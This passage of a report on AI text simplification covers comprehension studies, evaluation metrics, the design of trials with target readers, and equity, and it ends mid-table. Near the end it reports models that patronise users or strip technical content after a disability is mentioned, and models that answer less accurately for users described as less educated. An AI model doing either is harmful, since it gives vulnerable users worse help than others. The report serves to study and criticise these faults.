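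The gain was about the same whatever a person's vocabulary or working memory. That is encouraging, but the participants filled in an online survey, so they probably did not include adults who can barely read. The editing also cut the section on the trial's purpose from 416 words to 203 and removed any mention of the tumour biopsy, the two scans and the blood samples. A patient would have to find those elsewhere in the form.

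### Shorten the text or explain it?

Language teachers have argued for decades about whether to make a text easier by removing its hard words or by explaining them. The linguist Michael Long favoured explanation, which researchers call elaboration. The table applies the options to an invented sentence from a tenancy letter.

| Method | Wording |
|---|---|
| Original | The landlord must return the deposit within 30 days. |
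| Simplification | The landlord must give you your money back in 30 days. |
| Elaboration | The landlord must return the deposit, the money you paid before you moved in, within 30 days. |
| Modified elaboration | The landlord must return the deposit. This is the money you paid before you moved in. You must get it within 30 days. |

The simplified sentence is easy to read, but "your money" could mean the rent, and its reader may not recognise "deposit" in the landlord's next email. Long objected that simplified texts use mostly words that learners already know, so they teach little. They can also be choppy and leave out the connections that readers need to practise making.

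The early experiments were inconclusive. In 1994 Yano, Long and Ross found no significant overall difference between elaborated and original texts, although the elaborated ones helped with some types of question. The elaborated texts were 50% longer, and readers got no extra time. Oh (2001) found that elaboration helped with every type of question. Many of the studies were small. For example, one by Crossley and colleagues had 48 participants.

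Huang and Supasiraprapa (2025), in *The Effects of Input Modification on L2 Reading Comprehension*, ran a more careful test with 143 Chinese university students of English at about B1 level or higher. Each of the three classes read a different version of one article and answered 15 questions with the text in front of them. Before and after reading, the students were also tested on the meanings of 18 rare words from the article.

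| Version | Words | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Correct answers | New words learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,083 | 11.1 | 46% | 1.1 |
| Elaborated | 1,518 | 12.3 | 64% | 3.5 |
| Modified elaborated | 1,539 | 11.5 | 72% | 3.9 |

The classes that read the two elaborated versions scored significantly higher than the class that read the original, and did not differ significantly from each other. Only one class read each version, so a stronger class could explain part of the gap, although all three had scored nearly the same on an earlier English test. The elaborated text was harder than the original by the Flesch-Kincaid formula, so a program that aims for the lowest grade level would have rejected a version that raised scores by 18 points.

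The study had no simplified version, so it can't show whether explaining works better than shortening. The extra length is also a drawback. These students had 40 minutes and were used to studying, but a tired parent reading a school letter may give up on a text that is 40% longer.

### What language models do for learners

Experiments with AI-simplified texts have given conflicting results. In *Does AI Simplification of Authentic Blog Texts Improve Reading Comprehension* (Çelik, Yangın Ersanlı and Arslanbay, 2024), 105 Turkish university students read English blog posts in their original form and as simplified by ChatGPT. The students scored significantly higher on the simplified texts, both in comprehension and in drawing inferences.

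In *Comprehensibility of AI-generated and human simplified texts for L2 learners*, Murphy Odo (2025) found that second-language readers understood an original passage as well as an AI-simplified version once the analysis accounted for their familiarity with the topic. A version simplified by human experts was no easier to understand, so the result may reflect the passage or the test more than the AI. An earlier experiment by Murphy Odo, reported in *Automatic text simplification* (2022), tested an older program on 61 Korean learners of English. According to Huang and Supasiraprapa, Murphy Odo concluded from this and other research that careful human simplification makes texts easier more reliably than software does.

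Studies may conflict partly because they ask different questions. *The effect of text modification on comprehension and the exploration of perceptions* reports an experiment with 230 B1 learners of Turkish, half of whom read a modified text and half the authentic one. Their overall scores did not differ significantly. Readers of the modified text did better on two questions about the passages that had changed, so a test made up of such questions would have shown a large benefit. Learners found the authentic text harder, but their written comments on it were more interpretive. Modifying a text also helps less when learners can already follow the original.

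Simplification seems to save second-language readers more effort than it saves native speakers. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) compares how long people looked at each word in original and simplified news paragraphs. Reading speed rose significantly for 69% of second-language readers and 42% of native speakers. On average, second-language readers saved 32 milliseconds a word and native speakers saved 12, or about 16 and 6 seconds on a 500-word page. The time saved may help someone reach the end of a letter, but faster reading does not necessarily mean better understanding, as the Austrian participants who skimmed showed.

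The right kind of rewriting also depends on the learner's level. *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (Wu, Arase and Nagata, 2025) draws on earlier research to argue that learners at low and intermediate levels benefit from easier words, restructured sentences and some deletion, while advanced learners benefit mainly from easier words and gain less from deletion. Language models tend to delete too much, so an advanced learner who asks for a "simple" version may lose information for little benefit.

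A model can also be trained to leave some useful new words in. *Aligning Sentence Simplification with ESL Learner's Proficiency for Language Acquisition* (2025) describes a system that rewards a model for using vocabulary suited to a learner's level. The system increased the share of such words, but it can't yet hold a text to a set mix, such as 95% at the learner's level and 5% just above it. New words belong in a lesson, but the reader of a letter about a deposit needs to get the money back. Keeping a new word and explaining it helps the reader both learn the word and act on the letter.

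### Beginners and less-resourced languages

*Right at My Level* (2026) found that even the best language models it tested struggled to write reliably at the easy levels beginners need, and in languages other than English. It also reports that readers need to know 95% to 98% of the words in a text to read it fluently, so a 300-word letter can contain only 6 to 15 unknown words.

In Russian, for example, the model that Mustakova and Sorokin used reached the intended level for 74% of science texts at B1, 51% at A2 and only 9% at A1 before any special training, as judged by their automatic scorer. Training improved these results a great deal, but no learners read the texts. Russian has plenty of text for a model to learn from but lacks text labelled by level, and a language like Estonian has less of both. This shortage affects Estonians who have trouble reading, and immigrants learning Estonian,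 more than it affects a Somali speaker in London who reads letters in English.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Many studies ask people only whether they understood a text. Seo, Yook and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations*, ran two experiments in Korean with a total of 1,000 adults. The texts described digital therapeutics (software treatments for medical conditions) for insomnia and nicotine dependence. In each experiment, half of the participants read the manufacturer's text and half read a version by GPT-4o. Participants rated their own understanding from 0 to 4 before and after reading.

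| Experiment | Manufacturer's text | GPT-4o version |
|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 1.34 to 1.38 | 1.29 to 1.61 |
| Nicotine dependence | 1.32 to 1.35 | 1.30 to 1.55 |

The GPT-4o versions produced significantly larger gains, though people still rated their understanding below the middle of the scale. Participants answered no factual questions about the treatments, so the experiments can't show whether they learned anything. The GPT-4o versions also had bold type and clear paragraphs, unlike the manufacturer's plain text, and the layout alone may have made them look easier.

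*Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) measured how readers rated summaries of 50 medical papers and how well they understood them. The readers were 150 online workers in the United States, 95% of whom always spoke English at home. Each paper had one summary written by a person and six written by GPT-4 from different prompts. Readers rated the GPT-4 summaries about as highly as the human ones, and the GPT-4 summaries had better readability scores. But readers answered significantly more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the human summaries. The prompt that asked for simplicity produced the summaries that readers rated least simple.

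The paper's discussion says that readers also recalled more from the human summaries, but its results show no significant difference in recall. The data were also noisy. Only 34% of the responses remained after filtering out failed attention checks and unusual completion times, although Guo and colleagues report similar patterns in that subset. GPT-4 is also an old model by late-2026 standards.

Guo's and Google's findings seem to conflict because the studies made different comparisons. Google's readers did better with AI text than with difficult originals, while Guo's did worse with AI text than with summaries that people had already written for the public. Two later medical studies, which compared AI text with ordinary clinical documents, fit this pattern. *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* reports better answers to comprehension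 questions after ChatGPT simplified several kinds of medical report, though the gain for pathology reports was not significant. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* found that an AI-written letter improved comprehension and satisfaction among the general public and healthcare students. An organisation may therefore gain from an AI draft if it has no simplified version, but may lose by replacing good human summaries.

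Adults understood medical reviews better on average with a newer AI system than with expert-written summaries, but the system also let them ask questions. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 US adults read expert-written summaries of three reviews. For three other reviews, they first put questions to a chatbot based on GPT-5.2, which then wrote each of them a personal summary. The average comprehension score was 9.03 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the chatbot. Twenty-seven people did better with the personal summaries and 13 did worse. The chatbot always came second, so practice may explain some of the gain, and the conversation may have taught people as much as the summary did.

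Participants rated the personal summaries higher on all nine measures of quality, but their ratings barely correlated with their scores. In separate tests, giving GPT-5.2 a reader's profile also made its added explanations less reliable. The share that an automatic check could confirm from medical literature fell from 64% to 51%. An unconfirmed explanation may still be true, but a reader without medical training has no way to tell.

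In Google's trial, readers of the simplified biology and literature passages were significantly more confident in their answers, but Guidroz and colleagues do not list those subjects among the areas with significant gains in accuracy. Greater confidence without better understanding can do harm, because doubt makes people ask for help. Suppose 40 out of 100 tenants misunderstand a letter, and half of those 40 feel unsure and phone the office. The other 20 act on a mistake. If a simplified version leaves the same 40 mistaken but only 10 of them unsure, 30 act on a mistake, even though a survey would show that readers preferred the new letter.

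Extra confidence helps the other 60 tenants, who understood the letter, because it may save them a worried phone call or encourage them to claim what they are owed. A satisfaction survey combines the two groups. To separate them, the office would have to ask each reader what the letter requires and how sure they are of the answer.

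## How should a simplification tool be evaluated?

Most developers judge simplification tools by automatic scores, because a program can score thousands of texts in the time a person takes to read one. The scores can catch a tool that returns its input unchanged or writes nonsense. But none measures whether a reader understood the text, and several are higher for a version that has lost information.

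### Scores that compare words

SARI, one of the most common scores, compares a tool's output with the original and with a reference, a person's simplification of the same text. It rewards a tool for adding, deleting and keeping words, according to Moreno and Martínez, and the reference determines which words count.

Take an invented rule: "Tenants must notify the council within 14 days unless in hospital." The human reference is "You must tell the council within 14 days unless in hospital." A tool produces "You must tell the council within 14 days." SARI has three parts:

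- **Adding.** The tool added "you" and "tell", exactly the words that the reference writer added, so it scores 1.
- **Keeping.** The tool kept six words of the original. The reference writer kept the same six and three more. The tool was right about 6 out of 6 and found 6 out of 9, which combine (as a harmonic mean) to 0.8.
- **Deleting.** The tool deleted five words, and the reference writer deleted only two of those, so it scores 2/5 = 0.4.

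The average is 0.73, which researchers usually write as 73. The table adds two more versions and gives the Flesch-Kincaid grade for each. The original's grade is 10.2.

| Tool's version | Fault | SARI | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You must tell the council within 14 days." | Exception missing | 73 | 3.8 |
| "You must tell the council within 40 days unless in hospital." | Wrong deadline | 80 | 6.9 |
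| "You have 14 days to tell the council, or longer if you are in hospital." | None | 53 | 6.0 |

The only accurate version has the lowest SARI score because it uses words that the reference writer didn't choose. The full metric also counts runs of two, three and four words, which changes the scores to 72, 65 and 30 and puts the accurate version even further below the others. More references help a little, but no set can contain every good wording.

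The version without the exception gets a lower Flesch-Kincaid grade. If a developer set a tool to keep rewriting until it reached grade 5, the tool would reject the accurate sentence and accept the one that could lead a hospital patient to lose their tenancy. *Medical Knowledge Simplification for Patients in the Era of LLMs* (2026) describes a system that works this way, checking the grade of its answers to patients' questions and trying again if the grade is too high. It reached its target for all 20 answers, and the average grade of answers to hard questions fell from 11.8 to 5.0. A model that can retry will nearly always reach a target grade, so this success rate is not evidence that the answers kept the warnings patients need.

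*I Am Not a Kiddo!* (2026) points out that a response can lose all its formal definitions and technical vocabulary and still keep the same grade-level score.

Flesch-Kincaid is a poor measure even of how easy a text seems. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. Flesch-Kincaid, the formula that researchers in the field used most, had a correlation of 0.16 with the ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Six of the eight formulas had correlations below 0.3. Raters gave one summary 4.05 out of 5 for ease, while most of the formulas put it at college level or above. It contains the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome", which the formulas penalise, but it also explains that this is a very serious lung disease.

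### Documents that miss their grade targets

If the formula penalises explained terms, good Easy Read and plain-language texts may fail it. Kumar and colleagues found an apparent example when they used 28 metrics to score 33 documents that four US organisations had rewritten in plain language.

| Organisation | Documents | Average grade | Words per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| State disability council | 8 | 13.3 | 21.4 |
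| Regional advocacy organisation | 11 | 11.1 | 21.3 |
| Autistic Self Advocacy Network | 5 | 7.5 | 14.1 |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | 9 | 8.9 | 13.3 |

Rewriting lowered the average grade from 14.7 to 10.2 (about 10.5 when weighted by number of documents rather than equally by organisation). Ten of the 33 documents reached grade 8 or below, the level usually advised for the general public in the US. One reached grade 6 and none reached grade 5, although the regional organisation aims for grades 4 to 5. The practitioners still judged their documents successful, saying that readers gave good feedback and that accuracy required legal terms, which they preferred to define. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the published targets may miss what matters most in this work.

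The documents may be too hard. Legal terms explain the long words but not the long sentences. In the documents from the state council and the regional organisation, 35% and 41% of sentences had more than 20 words. The evidence of success comes from the writers. Kumar and colleagues interviewed staff at only two of the four organisations in the table, the two with the highest grades. The feedback they mention includes council members who found the summaries helpful, but a member who gave up on a summary may not have told anyone. No reader with an intellectual disability answered questions about any of the 33 documents, and Kumar and colleagues say their study can't show what such readers understood.

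The formula may overstate the difficulty of a text that defines "budget resolution" and then uses it ten times. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network allows for this, but Kumar and colleagues don't report doing so. The state council's documents could still be too hard for most of their intended readers.

### Learned metrics and models as judges

Some newer metrics learn from quality ratings. LENS, for English, is a neural network trained on people's scores for simplified sentences. German had too few such scores, so for *DETECT*, Korobeynikova, Battisti and colleagues (2025) had three small language models rate simplified German sentences, then trained a metric on those ratings. Three experts then scored 360 simplified news sentences. The table shows how closely each measure tracked the experts' scores. BLEU counts word sequences that the output shares with the reference, and BERTScore compares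 the words' meanings.

| Measure | Simplicity | Meaning preserved | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARI | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| BLEU | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| BERTScore | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| DETECT | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Three model judges, averaged | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

SARI's score of 0.04 for meaning indicates almost no relationship. The model judges did best, and they did well on meaning, but every measure was weak on simplicity. The three experts also agreed with each other much less on simplicity (0.37) than on meaning (0.78), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so a metric can't closely match their simplicity judgments.

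The model judges' worst mistakes, and the ones that matter most to an organisation, were high scores for bad simplifications. Korobeynikova and colleagues found a cluster of sentences that the experts scored below 20 out of 100 and the models scored between 40 and 100. A council that published everything with a passing score would publish some of these. The models also separated simplicity from meaning less well than the experts did. Their scores for the two had a correlation of 0.82, against 0.25 for the experts. They sometimes gave the same sentence different scores on different runs, and they didn't reliably penalise invented content. These models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably do better. The test covered only single sentences from the news.

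DETECT's rule for combining scores is worth copying. If any of the three scores is below 25, the lowest one becomes the overall score. Otherwise, the overall score is a weighted average. A fluent, simple sentence that loses the meaning therefore can't get a good overall score, as long as the judge notices the loss. Under Google's scoring, one extra point of readability could make up for several missing claims.

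Legal texts need a stricter test of meaning. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) reports that no existing metric checked whether a simplified sentence still had the same legal effect, and presents one trained on people's judgments of French insurance contracts. *Profiling German Text Simplification with Model-Fingerprints* (Klöser, Beele and Kraft, 2026) describes a program that gives separate scores for contradictions, missing content, grammar, readability and several other properties, instead of a single score. In one example, a sentence about unusual weather, lost harvests and economic institutes that expect much higher inflation in Germany is shortened to "Because of bad weather, experts predict higher prices". The short version is correct and easy to read, but it gets a low content score because it leaves out details such as the lost harvests. A classifier could often tell from a text's scores which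 model or prompt had produced it. That makes the scores useful for debugging a tool, but it doesn't show that readers understand higher-scoring texts better.

Models can also judge how hard a text is. In the study by Cachola and colleagues, the best of five models had a correlation of 0.56 with people's ratings of ease, far ahead of the formulas. But *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (Thieffry and Martinc, 2026) describes an earlier test in which models beat the best formula on only 6 of 14 datasets. In its own experiments, models did better when they reasoned before answering and when the prompt included one example of each level. Removing the definitions of the levels from the prompt lowered one model's correlation with the official levels from 0.60 to 0.47. Easy Read has no agreed definition to put in the prompt, so two organisations could get different verdicts on the same leaflet. *German4All*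 (2025) reports a related problem. Its judge tended to rate how complex a text was in absolute terms instead of whether it suited its intended level.

### Simulated readers

A developer could also have a model answer questions about the text as if it were the reader. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, tested this using nearly 72,000 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged 8 to 11. The pupils got 68.7% of the questions right. Six models told to answer as a typical 10- or 11-year-old who might make mistakes got between 95.6% and 98.5%. Random guessing got 38%, but its spread of scores was closer to the pupils' than any model's was.

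A simulated reader who gets 97% right with the original text can't show that a simplified version is easier. Stronger models make the problem worse, since the strongest in each family were the least like children. Balog and Bakken narrowed the gap between models and children by limiting how many facts from the text the model could hold while it answered. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found the same fault in a different test, where models told to act as weaker students failed to suppress what they knew.

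Some evidence favours simulation. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) used simulated students to predict which maths questions real students would find hard, and its predictions correlated with the real results at 0.75 to 0.82. Models that were worse at maths simulated students better. But the simulation did not reliably predict which wrong answer students would choose. That matters for an official letter, because a tenant who thinks the deadline is a month later than it is will act differently from one who thinks they needn't reply. Results for reading are weaker. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, tested 18 models, and the highest correlation between the models' confidence and the real difficulty of the questions was 0.56. They advise against piloting a test on models instead of people.

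Calibration can make a simulated reader more realistic. In *KnowledgeGain*, Soós, Jiang and Wu (2026) asked 30 science and technology undergraduates questions about research findings before and after they read about them. Each question had an "I do not know" option. A model that answered the questions directly was far too accurate and never chose that option. The researchers then made the model answer from a short summary of what it had read, and adjusted its settings to bring its mix of right, wrong and "I do not know" answers closer to the students'. The match was close for news articles and scientific abstracts but weaker for social media posts. This simulator represents undergraduates. To simulate adults with intellectual disabilities, researchers would first have to collect many answers from them, which means running the test that the simulation was supposed to replace. They could then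 use the simulator to screen later drafts.

A model that reads better than the intended readers can still help developers find lost content quickly, before they test the text with those readers. If such a model can't answer a question from the simplified text, the answer is probably missing from it. The developer also has to ask the question without any text, since the model may already know the answer. *Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items* (Säuberli and Clematide, 2024) uses a similar pair of checks on the questions themselves, measuring how easily somebody can guess the answer and whether the text makes it answerable.

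### Why experts, students and online workers mislead

Proxy readers are quicker to recruit than target readers, but each kind misleads evaluators differently. Experts already know what a text is supposed to mean and fill in missing information without noticing. They also tend to judge a text by whether it follows the rules. In Carrer's study, experts approved a system on that basis, but it gave readers no measurable gain.

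Students usually understand the original, so simplifying it can't help them much. Säuberli and colleagues suggest that the students in the Austrian study were more sensitive to errors of grammar and meaning than the participants with intellectual disabilities. If so, a panel of students could reject a clumsy text that its intended readers understand, or approve a polished one that they don't.

Online workers earn more per hour if they read faster, and many of the responses in Guo's study failed the attention and timing checks. Careful responses from fluent workers can show that a summary is clearer than a journal article, but not that a person who reads at the level of a seven-year-old can use it.

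Even one group of target readers can be a poor proxy for another. In an experiment that Moreno and Martínez describe, older adults marked more words as difficult than people with intellectual disabilities did. But the difference is hard to interpret, because people may not mark every word they don't understand.

Experts are still the right people to check accuracy against the original, but they need a large enough sample. If a lawyer checks 30 letters and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could be almost 10%. If the lawyer checks 300 letters and finds none, the upper limit is about 1%.

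### A test with target readers

A good trial compares four versions of each text: the original, a simplified version written by a trained person, the AI tool's unedited output, and the tool's output after a person has reviewed and corrected it.

| Comparison | What an organisation learns |
|---|---|
| AI alone and the original | Whether the tool helps people who would otherwise get the ordinary letter |
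| AI alone and the human version | Whether readers lose anything if the tool replaces the writer |
| Reviewed AI and AI alone | Whether the review is worth paying for |
| Reviewed AI and the human version | Whether an editor with the tool can match a writer without it |

The Austrian study had no reviewed version, and the Open Book trial had only originals and reviewed drafts, so neither could show what review contributes. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), experts who edited AI drafts restored technical terms and corrected the strength of the claims. Such edits make a text more accurate but may make it harder to read, so both the raw and reviewed versions need testing with readers.

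The trial could then run as follows.

1. **Fix the texts.** The researchers choose real documents of the kind the tool will handle, including some long ones with exceptions. They record the model, its date and the prompt, and use the first output for each text. Picking the best of several outputs would test the person who picked it.

2. **Ask for consent in a form people can use.** The information sheet should be in Easy Read, with somebody available to go through it. It should explain that the researchers are testing the text and not the reader, and that people can stop at any time. Asking each person to explain the study in their own words shows whether they have understood it. Taking part and sharing data need separate questions: five people in the Austrian study did not agree to the publication of their anonymised answers.

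3. **Write the questions from the original.** The writer should not see any simplified version. Most questions should concern what the reader has to know or do, such as a deadline, an exception or a right to appeal. Each question needs an "I do not know" option and a separate "The text does not say" option. A few target readers should try the questions first. Säuberli's team had three people test the app and three more try out the whole procedure.

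4. **Measure what people know already.** Participants answer some of the questions before they read. Soós and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement, so a person who goes from 40% to 55% has made 15 of a possible 60 points, or a quarter of the possible gain. Researchers should also report the plain scores, because asking a question beforehand can draw attention to the answer.

5. **Share out the versions.** With twelve texts and four versions, each person reads three texts in each version and never meets the same text twice. Across the whole group, every text appears equally often in every version, and the order is random.

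6. **Count lost answers as failures.** The answer key comes from the original and stays the same for all four versions, so "The text does not say" is a wrong answer even when the AI deleted the fact. The researchers should report separately how often readers chose it, because a reader who notices a gap may phone to ask.

7. **Ask for a practical decision.** The participant might circle the last possible day on a calendar, choose which of three envelopes to post, or find the right phone number. Moreno and Martínez describe tests of this kind with older adults and people with intellectual disabilities, in which researchers timed how long people took to find something in a document and counted how many succeeded.

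8. **Test recall later.** A week afterwards, the researchers ask two or three of the most important questions again, without the text. This matters a lot for advice about medicines and less for a letter that stays on the fridge.

9. **Report each group separately.** People with intellectual disabilities, dyslexic readers, deaf readers and language learners should each have their own results, with the range of scores as well as the average. The report should also state how many people could not finish, since leaving them out makes every version look easier.

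Someone other than the vendor should recruit the participants and run the sessions. The researchers should also time the human writers and the reviewers, because one of the organisations in Kumar's study stopped using AI when checking its output took more time than the AI saved.

### Separating the reader from the text

In such a trial, some people read better than others and some questions are harder than others. If the better readers happened to get more of the AI versions, the tool would look good by luck. Säuberli's team dealt with this by using a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, with an extra term for the version of the text. Leaving out a constant, it is

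chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(A − Q − V))

where A is the reader's ability, Q is the difficulty of the question and V is the difficulty of the version. The computer estimates all three from the pattern of answers. When A equals Q + V, the chance is 50%.

Suppose a reader has ability A = 0.2, a question has difficulty Q = 0.3, and the original text has difficulty V = 0. Then A − Q − V is −0.1, and the chance of a correct answer is 47.5%, the same as the average score in the Austrian study. A simplified version with difficulty −0.4 raises A − Q − V to 0.3 and the chance to 57.4%. The table shows the effect of the same simplified version in two other cases.

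| Reader and question | Original | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Ability 0.2, question 0.3 | 47.5% | 57.4% |
| Ability 2.8, question 0.3 | 92.4% | 94.8% |
| Ability 0.2, question 2.3 | 10.9% | 15.4% |

The text improved by the same amount in every row, raising the odds of a correct answer by about half. But the strong reader gains 2.4 points and the weaker one gains 9.9, because the strong reader already answered almost every question correctly. A trial with students could therefore miss an improvement that would be obvious with the readers who need it. Questions that are far too hard also hide improvement.

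The model makes two assumptions that researchers should check. The first is that a version of a text helps every reader by the same amount on the ability scale, when some people may gain a lot and others nothing. Säuberli's team fitted separate models for the two groups, which accounts for differences between the groups but not within them. The second is that a person who understands nothing will get every question wrong, which is false for multiple-choice questions because people can guess.

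### How many answers a trial needs

Suppose an organisation would consider a tool worthwhile if it raised readers' scores from the Austrian group's 47.5% to 57.5%. The number of independent answers needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.475 and p₂ is 0.575. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size. The result is 7.84 × 0.494 / 0.01, or about 390 answers per version. The Austrian study had 288 answers per version from the participants with intellectual disabilities, and 234 for the machine version after the researchers dropped the unanswerable questions. A ten-point gain could easily have escaped it.

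Answers from the same person aren't independent, either. Someone who reads well gets many questions right, so a person's twelfth answer adds less information than another person's first. If each person reads only one version and answers 12 questions, and the correlation between answers from the same person is 0.2, the trial needs 1 + 11 × 0.2 = 3.2 times as many answers as it would if they were independent. That is about 1,240 answers from just over 100 people for each version, or more than 400 people for all four. The 0.2 is only an illustration, and a pilot would have to estimate the actual correlation.

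The design in the steps above needs far fewer people, because everyone reads all four versions and serves as their own comparison. How many fewer depends on how much the benefit varies between people and between texts. Adding texts usually helps more than adding questions about the same text, since a tool may do well on one text and badly on another.

Smaller gains take many more answers to detect. Detecting a rise of 3.9 points, the size Google found among fluent adults, would take about 2,560 independent answers per version. A charity can't run a trial like that alone, and measuring each reader group separately multiplies the number of answers needed. Several public bodies could run one trial together, since they would share its results.

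A charity can learn a lot by testing a simplified letter on a handful of readers. If three out of six circle the wrong date, the letter needs rewriting, even without a significance test. But a test with six people can't show that one tool is better than another, or that a letter they all understood is safe for everybody else.

### Fatigue, guessing, familiarity and pay

Reading is tiring for people who find it hard. The Austrian study held its sessions on separate days, with breaks, and limited groups of participants with intellectual disabilities to five so that staff could help, but some people still skimmed. Short sessions help, as does randomizing the order of the texts so that one version doesn't always come last. Evaluators should record reading times but shouldn't exclude people who skimmed. If someone gives up on the original but finishes the simplified version, the simplification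 has partly succeeded, and excluding that person would hide this.

Guessing inflates low scores. With four options, a reader who understands nothing gets about 25% right. If every wrong answer comes from a failed guess, a person who scores 47.5% knew only 30% of the answers, because (47.5 − 25) / 75 = 0.3. A person who scores 57.5% knew about 43%. The "I do not know" option reduces guessing, but some people will choose it out of caution and others will never choose it, so researchers should report how often each group did. The practical tasks are harder to guess, since a person who circles a random date on a calendar will rarely pick the right one.

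Most of the Austrian participants with intellectual disabilities were used to simplified German, and a text in a familiar style may look easier than it is. Säuberli and colleagues doubt that this effect was strong, because they would have expected the ratings to favour the simplified texts more clearly. A trial should still include people who have never seen Easy Read, since many people who receive a council's letters haven't. Participants may also already know the subject, as Buell's probably did with food, and the questions asked before reading are meant to detect this. All but one of the Austrian participants used a touchscreen every day, and a group without that experience would need practice or a paper version.

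Researchers should pay participants for their time, at the rate they would pay anyone else for similar work. Paying for correct answers would encourage people to guess or copy, and paying per text would reward skipping. A flat payment for each session avoids both problems, as long as people who stop early get it too. Otherwise, tired participants have a reason to stay and answer at random. The extra income could also reduce some participants' disability benefits, so researchers need to check the rules and explain them before anyone signs the consent form.

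## When does poorer simplified text become unequal treatment?

A trial with target readers can show what people understood. Whether the result is fair also depends on what everybody else gets. Compared with people who read the ordinary version, readers of simplified text can be worse off in five ways:

- The text tells them less about their rights and choices.
- Nobody checked the text before it reached them.
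- They can't check it themselves, because they can't read the original.
- It talks to them as if they were children.
- A chatbot gives them worse answers because of signs that they have little education or a disability.

### Missing rights and errors that readers can't catch

A letter refusing someone a benefit usually gives the reason, the right to appeal and the deadline. An Easy Read version might say only "You will not get this money." That is true, but a reader who doesn't know about the appeal is unlikely to make one, so in practice only people who can read the ordinary letter have that right. The difficulty of the subject doesn't justify the omission, because "You can ask us to look at this again before 3 May" is also easy to read.

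People can also miss a right because they never find the page that explains it. *The Vocabulary Gap Is an Equity Gap* (2026) tested search systems with pairs of questions about US public benefits. The same passage answered both questions in a pair, but one used official wording and the other used everyday words. Systems that match words handle the two questions differently because agency documents rarely use the everyday words. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, and they note that newer systems, which compare meanings, may not have this gap.

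Somebody normally approves a standard letter before it is sent to thousands of people. If software then simplifies each copy automatically, the simplified versions may go out unchecked. Freyer, Kempt and Klöser (2024), in *Easy-read and large language models*, an ethical analysis from Germany, warn of a "responsibility gap", in which a bad simplification does harm but no person is clearly responsible for it.

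Failing to check simplified text does more harm when readers can't compare it with the original themselves. Suppose a tool gets the deadline wrong in 20 of every 1,000 letters. If 1,000 fluent readers also receive the original and half of them compare the two, ten will still have the wrong date. Among 1,000 people who can't read the original, all 20 will. The error rate is the same for both groups, but the errors harm twice as many people in the second. A note asking readers to check the original would not help those who can't read it, and they need a check most.

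Readers who need Easy Read could look for the facts elsewhere, but Freyer and colleagues point out that the other sources may not be in Easy Read either. Many people ask a relative or support worker, who also notices when a letter looks like a scam. Freyer and colleagues compare this helper to a taster who tries food before someone else eats it. They acknowledge that such screening is paternalistic. A tool that lets people do without the screening gives them more independence, but it also rewrites a scam letter as clearly as a real one.

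### Being addressed as a child

Human writers can talk down to readers too, as in the official Easy Read texts that replaced explanations with "must" and "have to". Language models may also simplify an answer without being asked. *I Am Not a Kiddo!* tested this with 500 questions in ten subjects and five open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered every question with no information about the user, and again after each of 26 mentions of a disability, such as "I use a wheelchair for mobility", producing 65,000 pairs of answers.

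In one example, a user asked for a derivation of the Black-Scholes equation, which is used in finance to price options. When the user mentioned no disability, the answer gave the full derivation. When the user had first asked about settings for a screen reader (software that reads text aloud), the answer contained no equations, compared an option to an insurance policy, and offered more mathematics on request. Screen readers can read equations aloud, so blindness was no reason to remove them.

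In the study, the tone of answers became more patronising after users mentioned conditions such as autism or dyslexia than after they mentioned a sensory or physical disability. The study's index of lost technical content, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.34. However, the index counts what an answer loses and ignores what it gains, so it would be above zero even for two answers to an identical prompt, because models vary their wording. The study generated only one answer per experimental condition, so it can't show how much of the 0.34 comes from this variation.

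Two other results are more convincing. The average reading grade, which could have moved either way, fell by 0.9 after a disability was mentioned. In 300 comparisons by 100 people with relevant knowledge, raters preferred the answer written without mention of the disability 82% of the time. Three newer commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, showed the same fault, but the researchers tested them only on prompts that had already caused large effects in other models, so the results don't show how common it is in these three.

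Some people with an intellectual disability would want the simpler answer. A chatbot can give a full answer first and then offer a simpler version, so it doesn't have to guess from a diagnosis who wants one. The blind user in the example instead got a simpler answer with an offer of a fuller one, and would have had to ask twice for what other users got the first time.

### Worse answers for less educated users

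Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), tested whether models give less accurate answers to some people than to others in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. They gave three models 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, all multiple choice, and put a short biography of an invented user before each question. In one experiment, they changed the user's education and country but kept the rest of each biography nearly the same. The table shows the percentage of science questions each model answered correctly.

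| Model | No biography | US, more education | US, less education | Iran, more education | Iran, less education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
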